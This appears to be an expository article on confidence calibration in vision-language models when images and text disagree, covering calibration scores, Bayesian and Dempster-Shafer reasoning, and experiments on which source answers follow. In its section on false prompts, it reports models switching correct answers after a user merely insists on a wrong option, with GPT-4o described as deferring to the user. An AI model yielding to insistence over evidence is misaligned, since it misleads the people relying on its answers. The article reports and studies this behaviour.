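# Confidence calibration in vision-language models when image and text disagree

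## What confidence and calibration mean for models that read images

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, answer questions about medical images and operate computers from screenshots. A VLM can also give a confidence with its answer, such as "90%". That confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, compares this with weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them.

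A VLM's answer draws on several sources that can disagree, as when a caption names an animal that is not in the photograph. The overseer, meaning the person or automated checker who decides whether to accept the answer, often doesn't examine the image, and the model's confidence may then be the only warning. Confidence works as a warning only if it falls when the inputs conflict or when the image is unclear or absent.

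### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example, from Alibaba's family of open models. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches (for example, 16 by 16 pixels in Vo's 2026 textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Further layers of the encoder mix information between patches, so that the numbers for a patch of fur also reflect the ear next to it. The connecting network then merges each two-by-two block of these lists into one visual token, a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words.

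The language model receives the visual tokens and the prompt together. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token of the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete. For an image $v$, a prompt $t$ and an answer made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(a \mid v, t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(a_j \mid v, t, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

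This formula gives neither the image nor the prompt priority, and how much each counts depends on training. Training also supplies a further source of information, because Alibaba's developers started from a finished language model. They first adjusted only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, before training all three parts together. The model had therefore been trained on a great deal of text about strawberries and dogs before it processed a picture of either. A learned expectation is something a model expects from training, such as that dogs have four legs.

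### Four cases

In an image-text conflict, the image supports one answer and the text supports another. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) gives examples involving objects, attributes and relations. The text may mention a cat when the image shows only a dog, describe a green apple as red, or place a cat on the table when it is on the floor.

An image can also contradict what a model has learned to expect, even when the prompt makes no false claim. Researchers study this with counterfactual images, which are altered to create this conflict. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant.

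Blur or darkness can hide the answer to a question about an image, but even a sharp photograph may not settle it, as when someone asks for the exact number of birds in a dense flock. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data and which further training cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The flock is mostly an aleatoric problem, while a clear picture of a rare tool that the model cannot name is an epistemic one.

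Lastly, the image may be missing because an upload failed or the user forgot to attach it. *MIRAGE* (2026) defines the "mirage effect" as an answer that describes a nonexistent image without expressing any uncertainty.

The right confidence differs between these cases. With no image, a question about the colour of a car has no answer, and the model should say so. With a blurred image, confidence should drop as the picture gets harder to read. If the question is about the colour of the blue strawberry in the picture, the evidence is plain and high confidence in "blue" is reasonable. When image and text conflict, the right confidence depends on how reliable each source is. An overseer cannot tell from a single score which of these situations has arisen. *HalluPrism* (2026) similarly objects that one score does not distinguish answers that rest on weak visual evidence from answers that would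 be the same without the image, or from answers that link the text to the image wrongly.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to obtain a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model then writes its stated confidence in its reply, as a number or in words, so the method works even with commercial models that return only text. However, the model generates this confidence much as it generates the rest of the reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that stated confidence may therefore be calibrated on average but still be a poor guide to the model's internal state on a particular input.

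Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer, as in the formula above. Because a product of many probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, researchers often average the logarithms of those probabilities instead. They may also use the entropy at each step, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These measures require access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives. In a hybrid method, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true".

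Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers agree in meaning. This needs only the model's text output, but each sample requires a full run of the model. It can also fail on short answers, because a model may repeat the same wrong word in every sample.

Researchers with access to a model's internal states, the numbers passed between its layers, can train a small classifier on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kang and colleagues note that such classifiers perform well but need labelled examples and may not generalize to another model or subject area.

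Abstention means declining to answer, or replying that the input does not settle the question. It amounts to a confidence score with only two levels. The problem is that a model can avoid wrong answers by abstaining too often. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested VLMs and multi-agent systems on answerable and unanswerable questions, and no system exceeded 65% accuracy on both.

### Three scores and a worked example

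For $n$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

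Error-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Writing $c^+$ for the confidence of the correct answer and $c^-$ for that of the wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c^+ = c^-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

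The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose a VLM generates 1,000 reports, each with a stated confidence of 95%. In 900 of them the image and text agree, and 95% of these reports are right. In the other 100 the image and text conflict, and only 50% are right.

The model gets 905 reports right (855 plus 50), or 90.5%. All the confidences fall into one bin, so ECE is 0.95 minus 0.905, or 0.045, which looks well calibrated. On the conflicting reports, though, the gap is 0.95 minus 0.50, or 0.45, ten times as large. AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong report is a tie. Of the 95 errors, 50 are in the tenth of the reports where the inputs conflict, and an overseer cannot use the confidence to find them.

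| Confidence the model states | Overall ECE | Gap on conflicting reports | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every report | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.088 |
| 90.5% on every report | 0 | 0.405 | 0.50 | 0.086 |
| 95% on consistent reports, 50% on conflicting ones | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.068 |

In the middle row, a developer could subtract 4.5 points from every confidence and reach a perfect ECE, while the model stayed about 40 points overconfident on conflicting inputs. Pavlovic gives a smaller example of the same flaw. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Pavlovic also shows that ECE changes with the number and width of the bins. An overall ECE is therefore of very little use for judging calibration when image and text conflict, and a study has to measure the conflicting inputs separately.

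Constant confidence also occurs in practice. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 Alibaba model, on 2,000 questions about photographs. Mean confidence was 0.999 and accuracy was 55.6%. The format may be part of the cause, since the probability of a one-word answer easily comes close to 1. Whatever the cause, an overseer could not use a threshold on that confidence to filter out the wrong answers.

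Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared most of these ways of obtaining confidence, though not classifiers on internal states, on twelve open VLMs from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families. Averaged over their benchmarks, stated confidence and abstention each reached an AUROC of only 0.60. The best entropy measure reached 0.67 and the true-or-false check 0.71. The best method based on agreement among ten samples reached 0.74, but took eleven times the computation of a plain answer. Of the stated confidences they could read, 80.7% were the maximum value. After they rescaled each method's scores to match observed error rates, every method had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, and a constant guess did equally well. The Brier score still separated the better methods from the worse, so it is useful to report alongside ECE.

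### Calibration without deliberate conflict

To judge whether conflict between image and text makes confidence less reliable, we need to know how reliable it is on ordinary inputs. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) reports an early measurement. In December 2023, the researchers showed GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 39 photographs taken in Japan, asked deliberately hard questions about counts and places, and requested a confidence between 0 and 100% for each answer. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time with an average confidence of 62.6%, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.113. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time with an average confidence of 88.4%, an ECE of 0.384. Asked to count the octopuses in a photograph of five, GPT-4V answered one and Gemini answered two, each with 100% confidence. Asked to count a flock of birds too dense to count, GPT-4V declined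 and gave 0% confidence, while Gemini answered 100 with 80% confidence. The exact figures mean little because the test used so few pictures and tried each only once. It shows little more than that the two models clearly differed in how they handled a question that could not be answered from the picture.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, ran a much larger test of stated confidence. They asked each model to reason step by step, then give an answer and a percentage for its confidence. The tasks included university-level questions with figures (the benchmark MMMU-Pro), mathematics with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision), factual questions about pictures, and video. They sorted the models into those that followed instructions without special training in reasoning, those that reasoned at length in text, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that could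 also use the image in their intermediate steps.

Xuan and colleagues then used a benchmark called IsoBench to give models the same information in two forms. For example, a mathematical function appeared once as a graph and once as a formula, with the same question each time. The table shows part of their results.

| Model | Kind | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVista ECE | IsoBench ECE, as image | IsoBench ECE, as text |
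|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasons with images | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.242 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | Reasons with images | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.388 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | Reasons in text | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.474 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | Follows instructions | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Follows instructions | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3 78B | Follows instructions | 55.1% | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.412 | 0.198 |

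For every model here except o3, calibration was worse when the information came as an image. The gap was largest in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 on formulas and 0.353 on pictures of the same functions. Xuan and colleagues explain that models solve the written versions easily and lose accuracy on the pictures, while their confidence often stays high. This suggests that stated confidence depends only weakly on how well a model has read the image, even when no other source contradicts the image. Calibration also got worse when the whole question was printed inside the image, this time for o3 and o4-mini too.

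Higher accuracy cannot fully explain o3's better calibration, although a model that always states 95% confidence will look better calibrated the more accurate it is. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only about three points more accurate than o1, yet its ECE was a fifth as large. On MathVista, the two had similar accuracy (50.0% and 46.7%), but o3's ECE was about half of o1's. Still, o3's ECE of 0.242 on MathVista is large, and o4-mini's 0.388 is not far from the ordinary models' results. The evidence for this category comes from only two models, both made by OpenAI, which has not published enough about them to show whether reasoning with images made the difference.

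Prompting improved calibration slightly. When Xuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL 72B describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering, its ECE on the image versions fell from 0.431 to 0.365. Developers can also train models directly for calibration.

Newer models still have this problem. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, had eight VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, match people's descriptions of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes to the right picture in a grid. Stated confidence was often higher than accuracy. ECE also rose as accuracy fell (a rank correlation of −0.96), as one would expect if confidence stays high whether or not the model can do the task.

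Probabilities over a fixed set of answers can look much better calibrated. In *UniJev*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) used the probability that each model gave its chosen option as its confidence. On 1,858 image questions, Qwen3.8-27B was right 78.9% of the time with an average confidence of 78.0% and an ECE of 0.027. Gemma4-26B was more accurate on the same questions but had an ECE of 0.124. On video questions, Gemma4-26B's average confidence was 93.8%, but it was right only 62.9% of the time.

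## How confident a reasoner should be when two sources disagree

Judging whether a VLM lowers its confidence enough when an image and a text disagree requires knowing the right confidence level. In simple cases, this level can be calculated with probability theory. It depends mainly on how often each source is right and whether both describe the same object.

### Two independent sources

Suppose an object is either red or blue, and a reasoner starts out thinking the two colours equally likely. A reading of the image gives the right colour 90% of the time, and a text gives the right colour 80% of the time. Let $R$ and $B$ stand for the object being red or blue, $i$ for the colour read from the image and $t$ for the colour in the text. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of red against blue:

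$$\frac{P(R \mid i, t)}{P(B \mid i, t)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(i \mid R)}{P(i \mid B)} \times \frac{P(t \mid R)}{P(t \mid B)}.$$

The image and the text each get their own factor only if they are independent given the object's colour, meaning that an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other.

In this example, red and blue are equally likely before either source is considered, so the prior odds are 1. An image reading of "red" is nine times as likely from a red object as from a blue one (0.9 against 0.1), and a text with "red" is four times as likely. If both sources give "red", the odds of red are 36 to 1, and the right confidence in red is 36/37, or 0.973. If the image reading is "red" but the text has "blue", the text multiplies the odds by one quarter instead of four. The odds of red are then 9 to 4, and the right confidence in red is 9/13, or 0.692.

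The two sources disagree in 26% of cases. A model that ignored the text and always stated 90% confidence would be about 21 points overconfident in those cases, even though its overall expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero.

A learned expectation enters through the first factor, the starting odds. If one strawberry in a hundred were blue, a reasoner that reads colours correctly 90% of the time and sees "blue" should give blue a probability of only 0.083 and still answer "red". If the picture were clear enough for the reasoner to be right 99.9% of the time, that probability would rise to 0.91. The right starting odds are hard to know, though, because people who ask about a strawberry's colour may well be looking at an unusual one.

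### Whether the text is about the same object

A caption may belong to another picture, or a patient's notes to another patient. Suppose there is an even chance that the text describes something else, in which case it is equally likely to contain "red" or "blue" whatever the object's colour. The image reading is red and the text is blue. The probability of this combination is 0.13 if the text is about the object and 0.25 if it isn't. The chance that the text is about the object therefore falls from 0.5 to

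$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.13}{0.5 \times 0.13 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.34.$$

If the text is about the object, confidence that it is red should be 0.692, as before. If the text isn't about the object, only the image counts and confidence should be 0.9. Weighting these two values by 0.34 and 0.66 gives 0.829.

The disagreement is thus evidence that the text is irrelevant, so confidence falls less than it otherwise would. Agreement also raises confidence less, to 0.944 instead of 0.973 when both sources indicate red. A modest drop in a VLM's confidence under conflict may therefore be reasonable. However, an overseer who sees only the 0.829 can't tell that the caption has probably been attached to the wrong picture, which may be more useful to know.

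People face a similar problem when they see a flash, hear a sound and have to judge where they came from. If both come from one place, the best estimate of that place is an average that weights each sense in inverse proportion to its variance (its average squared error). People come close to this rule when the senses nearly agree. For example, when they judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch, they rely less on sight as the view gets noisier.

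The rule of weighting each source by its reliability fails when the senses disagree widely. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, presented 19 people with brief flashes and sounds at five positions, 5 degrees apart, and asked them to report where each came from. The typical error was about 2 degrees for sight and 9 degrees for hearing. A person who always combined the two would give sight about 95% of the weight and place the sound almost where the flash was. But the flash shifted the reported position of the sound less as the distance between them grew.

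Körding and colleagues explained this with a model that first computes the probability of a common cause ($C=1$) from the visual and auditory signals $x_V$ and $x_A$. It then averages the estimates for one cause and for two:

$$\hat{s} = P(C{=}1 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{s}_{C=1} + P(C{=}2 \mid x_V, x_A)\,\hat{s}_{C=2}.$$

This is the same calculation as in the caption example, with positions instead of colours. With four fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in the responses, against 56% for a model that always combines the senses. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) describes the same gradual shift from combining to separating the senses in later studies. Körding and colleagues measured the positions people reported, not their confidence, so the results show how people weigh conflicting sources but not whether they know how uncertain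 they are.

They also found, in data from an earlier experiment, that people who perceived two separate causes tended to place the sound too far from the flash. The model reproduces this because people are more likely to perceive two causes when they mishear the sound as coming from further away. This matters for any study of conflict, because selecting cases where sources disagree also selects for errors. In the colour example, the image reading is wrong 10% of the time overall but 31% of the time when the text disagrees with it.

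### Separating conflict from ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence. Liu and Yager illustrate this with a coin in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*. Someone who knows the coin is fair should have a 50% belief in heads, but someone who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for any particular number.

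Dempster-Shafer theory represents this difference by dividing a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces the theory to Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s on upper and lower probabilities. Mass on {red} supports red, while mass on {red, blue} is uncommitted between the two. The belief in red is the mass on {red}, and its plausibility is that belief plus the mass on any larger set that includes red.

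To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers that both sets allow. Some products, such as red from one source and blue from the other, allow no answer. Their sum is the conflict, $\kappa$, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, have used to look for errors from inside VLMs. The rule discards the conflicting products and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

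$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa} \sum_{X \cap Y = A} m_1(X)\, m_2(Y), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{X \cap Y = \emptyset} m_1(X)\, m_2(Y).$$

Suppose the image supports red with weight 0.9, the text supports blue with weight 0.8, and the rest of each source's weight is uncommitted. The conflict is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The remaining products are 0.18 for red, 0.08 for blue and 0.02 uncommitted. Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives 0.643 for red, 0.286 for blue and 0.071 uncommitted.

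These masses differ from accuracies because an unreliable source can still guess correctly. A source that is reliable 90% of the time and otherwise guesses between two colours is right 95% of the time. The last column of the table converts the masses into accuracies this way and then applies Bayes' rule.

| Image | Text | Conflict | Red | Blue | Uncommitted | Bayesian probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
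| No evidence | No evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 on red | 0.1 on blue | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on red | 0.9 on blue | 0.81 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on red | 0.8 on blue | 0.72 | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.679 |

The first three rows have the same Bayesian probability but call for different responses. In the first two, an overseer needs a better image, and in the third, someone should find out why two apparently good sources disagree. A Bayesian can also draw these distinctions by tracking the evidence behind the probability, but the probability alone doesn't include them.

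The theory can also handle text that may be irrelevant. Liu and Yager describe someone who finds a scrap of newspaper forecasting a blizzard, trusts the forecast completely, and is 75% sure that the paper is today's. That person should assign 0.75 to a blizzard and leave 0.25 uncommitted, because an old newspaper is no evidence against a blizzard. Likewise, if there is a 50% chance that the caption belongs to another picture, its mass on blue should fall from 0.8 to 0.4, which lowers the conflict to 0.36 and raises the combined mass on red to 0.844.

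### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to the last step of Dempster's rule, which discards the conflicting mass and rescales the rest to sum to 1. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, works through his best-known case. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.0001. Rescaling raises the belief in a tumour to 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

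One reply is that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's favoured diagnosis, and if both are right to do so, only a tumour is left. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities in the ordinary way gives the same result. If each doctor instead puts 0.98 on the favoured diagnosis and 0.01 on a tumour, and leaves 0.01 uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives 0.49 each to meningitis and concussion and only 0.015 to a tumour. The tutorial credits Rolf Haenni with arguing in 2005 that the modelling was more to blame than the rule. The tutorial's own solution assumes only that at least one doctor is right, which puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion".

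*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no level of conflict marks where the rule stops being trustworthy, because with a limit of 0.70, one would accept a result at 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001. It also objects to discounting a source only after the rule has given a bad answer. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a reasoner who leaves some mass uncommitted from the start, as anyone using fallible readings of images should.

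Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper from 1986 that went online in 2013, proposed a stricter condition. They treat the two sources as two columns in a table of individual cases, and allow combination only if some table can be built with compatible entries in every row. The doctors' opinions fail this test. So do the masses of 0.9 on red and 0.8 on blue, because 90% of the rows would contain "red" in one column and only 20% would be uncommitted in the other. The condition therefore forbids combination when the sources conflict strongly, which is when a reasoner most needs guidance. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied with a different table-based model in which the restriction does not affect Dempster's rule.

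Other researchers changed how the combination rule handles conflict. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a milder version of Zadeh's example, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. Dempster's rule still gives all the mass to the diagnosis that both sources rated unlikely. Ronald Yager's rule gives that diagnosis 0.01 and leaves the other 0.99 uncommitted. The rule of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assigns each conflicting product to the pair of diagnoses in dispute, so 0.81 goes to "one of the two favoured diagnoses".

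With the red and blue masses above, Yager's rule would leave 0.74 of the mass uncommitted, while Dempster's rule leaves 0.071. Dempster's result is more useful to someone who must bet on a colour. An overseer deciding whether to open the image would do better with Yager's result, or with Dempster's result shown with the conflict of 0.72.

Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, criticizes the usual defence of the rule, which first treats the sources as independent and then removes the contradictory combinations, because knowing that some combinations are impossible already makes the sources dependent. He offers a new derivation from explicit assumptions that he calls "arguably reasonable". *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) still describes Zadeh's example as a critical failure of the theory and recommends possibility theory, which measures separately how possible and how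 necessary each answer is.

### When people disagree about the right answer

So far the object has had one true colour. But suppose 70 of 100 people call a piece of cloth in a photograph blue and 30 call it green. If a benchmark counts the majority label as correct, "blue" is right and the calibrated confidence in that answer is 100%. If it checks the answer against a randomly chosen person's label, the calibrated confidence is 70%.

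Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that fitting a calibration method to majority labels can worsen its calibration against individual annotators' labels. They studied temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident. In a small simulation, they included a group of inputs on which 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, and fitted the temperature to majority labels. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.033 to 0.011 when measured against majority labels, but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 against randomly drawn annotators' labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so the correction made the model more confident on inputs where people disagreed.

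Real labels gave a similar result. For an image classifier tested on small photographs with many human labels each, fitting the temperature to majority labels gave 2.03, while fitting it to the full range of labels gave 3.18. Across four sets of images and text, the best method using all the labels had 55 to 87% lower ECE against annotators' labels than ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen person's label per example worked as well as using the full range. However, these were classifiers, not VLMs, and the researchers simulated the disagreement among doctors for the two sets of medical images.

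Baan and colleagues object that ECE has no clear meaning when there is no single correct label. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this objection but still use ECE to measure the overconfidence a user would see when comparing the model's answer with one person's judgment. They also use the Brier score, which compares the model's probabilities with the whole range of labels.

Their medical examples raise a further difficulty. Whether cloth is blue or green may depend only on what people call it, but a biopsy can often show whether a mole is cancerous. If 70% of dermatologists call a mole harmless, the chance that it is harmless may be well above or below 70%. Before measuring calibration on ambiguous images, researchers therefore have to decide whether they want to predict people's labels or a fact people are unsure about.

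### Where the assumptions fail for VLMs

Independence is the least realistic assumption. A VLM's language model processes the image and the text together, and the text can change what the model takes from the image. Suppose that the model's reading of the image repeats the text in half of all cases, and that in the other half it is independent and right 90% of the time. When the text and the reading are both "red", the right confidence drops from 0.973 to 0.874. Visible disagreements drop from 26% of cases to 13%. The right confidence when they disagree is still 0.692, but many conflicts between the text and the picture itself never show up as disagreements. Captions written by another VLM with similar training raise a related problem, since both models may make the same mistakes.

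A reasoner also doesn't know how reliable each source is. In one case, the image looks red, but the text gives the color as blue and is right 80% of the time. If the image is so blurred that the reading is right only 60% of the time, a reasoner who still assumes 90% will state 69% confidence in red. Red will be right only 27% of the time, so "blue" is the better answer. VLMs seem prone to this error, since Xuan and colleagues found that models' stated confidence often stayed high on images they read badly.

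Trusting images or text by a fixed amount would not solve the problem. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, point out that a good camera may be reliable in daylight and useless in a dark tunnel. They built a system that estimates how reliable each source is for each input, and tested it on data in which they had damaged one source or another depending on the object's class. In very noisy conditions, it was up to 29% more accurate than systems with fixed reliabilities. Unlike an ordinary VLM, however, the system has a separate predictor for each source and receives information about where the damage is.

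The right confidence also depends on how often texts are wrong in the situation at hand, which the researcher controls in an experiment. If every text in a test is false, a Bayesian reasoner who expects 80% of texts to be true will state 69% confidence whenever their reading of the image contradicts the text, and will always be right. When they misread the image, their reading will match the false text, and they will state 97% confidence and always be wrong. Poor calibration on such a test could therefore come from a sensible assumption about ordinary texts. A fairer test would mix true and false texts and tell the model how common each is.

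## When the prompt contradicts the image: which source the answer follows

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a blue bus and writes that the bus is red. A VLM asked for the colour can answer "blue", answer "red" or point out the disagreement. Most experiments on image-text conflict record only which source the answer matches, not how confident the model is. Confidence still matters for interpreting their results, because one prominent explanation is that the answer follows the source the model is less uncertain about.

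### Early experiments with false prompts

Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, asked twelve open models questions from nine standard datasets, then asked again with an added line such as "The true answer is", followed by a wrong option. With this one line added, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 65% of cases. Indirect hints also misled the models, such as a remark that blue buses are rare in cities. When the researchers sampled 20 answers per question, the questions on which models were most often misled also tended to get the least consistent answers, an early sign that uncertainty plays a part in whether a model follows the prompt.

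In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 920 multiple-choice questions that all of them had already answered correctly from the pictures. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for a wrong option. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%. GPT-4o mini kept 16% of its right answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85%. Models were more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about at the start.

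The wording of the message also mattered. GPT-4o kept 80% of its right answers after messages that misinterpreted details of the picture, but only 26% after messages that simply insisted on the wrong option. Five of the seven open models did the opposite, keeping more right answers after simple insistence, though in one of them the gap was under two percentage points. Insistence adds very little evidence, so GPT-4o's result looks more like deference to the user than a weighing of two sources.

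Deng and colleagues (2025) described a general tendency to trust text over images as "blind faith in text", but not every model shows it. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions and told four small open models whether to report what the image showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when asked about the caption, often naming the object in the picture instead. Qwen2.5-VL often gave the caption's answer when asked about the image, but mainly on two datasets of tiny photographs. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) tested models on three-way conflicts between text, image and sound, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, chose the image 72% of the time and the text 7%.

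Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models had failed to encode one of the sources. On one dataset, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could recover both the pictured object and the captioned one, and could tell almost perfectly whether the two matched. The models' answers therefore didn't always use information that was available in their internal states. Accuracy correlated strongly (0.94) with how far the last layer's states grouped the examples by the requested source rather than the other one.

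### Which source is easier to use

A model's preference between text and image can reverse as a task gets harder. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) tested five models on mathematics problems, science problems and scene descriptions in which the text and image led to different answers. It counted only problems that a model solved when the two agreed. One task was to find the roots of a polynomial (the values at which it equals zero) from a formula and a plot. For the simplest polynomials, answers mostly followed the formula. For harder ones, answers increasingly followed the plot, because the algebra was more difficult while the roots, marked in red, were about as easy to read as before.

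Pezeshkpour and colleagues found preferences ranging from 56.8 points for the image to 85.1 points for the text across tasks and models. They also asked the models which source would be easier to use, and the stronger models usually named the one their answers had followed.

Harder questions can also push answers towards the text. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with prompts that misstated the number of objects in a picture. Models corrected the error when there were few objects but stopped doing so as the number grew. More objects are harder to count, but the number in the prompt remains easy to read. Both results fit the idea that answers follow the easier source, but testing it properly requires varying the difficulty of the image and the text separately.

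### The relative-uncertainty account

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, built such a test around the colour of a geometric shape. The images had 14 levels of difficulty, ranging from one large shape to a tiny one among 70 others, many of them overlapping it. The text always supported a different colour, at three levels of difficulty. It stated the colour directly, gave it through a second shape, or required outside knowledge, as in "the same as a morpho butterfly's wings".

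The researchers then gave each model the question with only the image, and again with only the text. In each case they measured the entropy of the model's answer, which is higher when its probability is more widely spread:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy rose with difficulty for both sources, so it was a reasonable measure of how hard each model found them. Writing $H_t$ for the entropy with text alone and $H_v$ for the entropy with the image alone, they defined relative uncertainty as

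$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}.$$

Relative uncertainty is negative when the model is more certain from the text and positive when it is more certain from the image. For example, suppose a model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two colours given only the text, and 60 to 40 given only the image. The entropies are 0.325 and 0.673 (with natural logarithms), and relative uncertainty is about −0.70. Because the formula divides by the total entropy, it gives the same value when both entropies are ten times smaller. A model that is nearly certain from either source can therefore get the same score as one that is quite unsure.

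Finally, the models received the conflicting image and text together. The main analysis used only cases where a model had answered correctly from each source alone. In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, answers became steadily less likely to follow the text as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. This pattern held both for cases with low total entropy and for cases with high total entropy.

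The curves fell at different places for different models, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the value at which a model follows each source half the time its balance point and treat it as a measure of inherent preference. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before their answers followed it half the time. The LLaVA models' balance points were near zero or above it.

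This separates preference from ability, which simple counts don't do. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point. The counts were misleading because more of the test cases were easier for Qwen2-VL to answer from the image.

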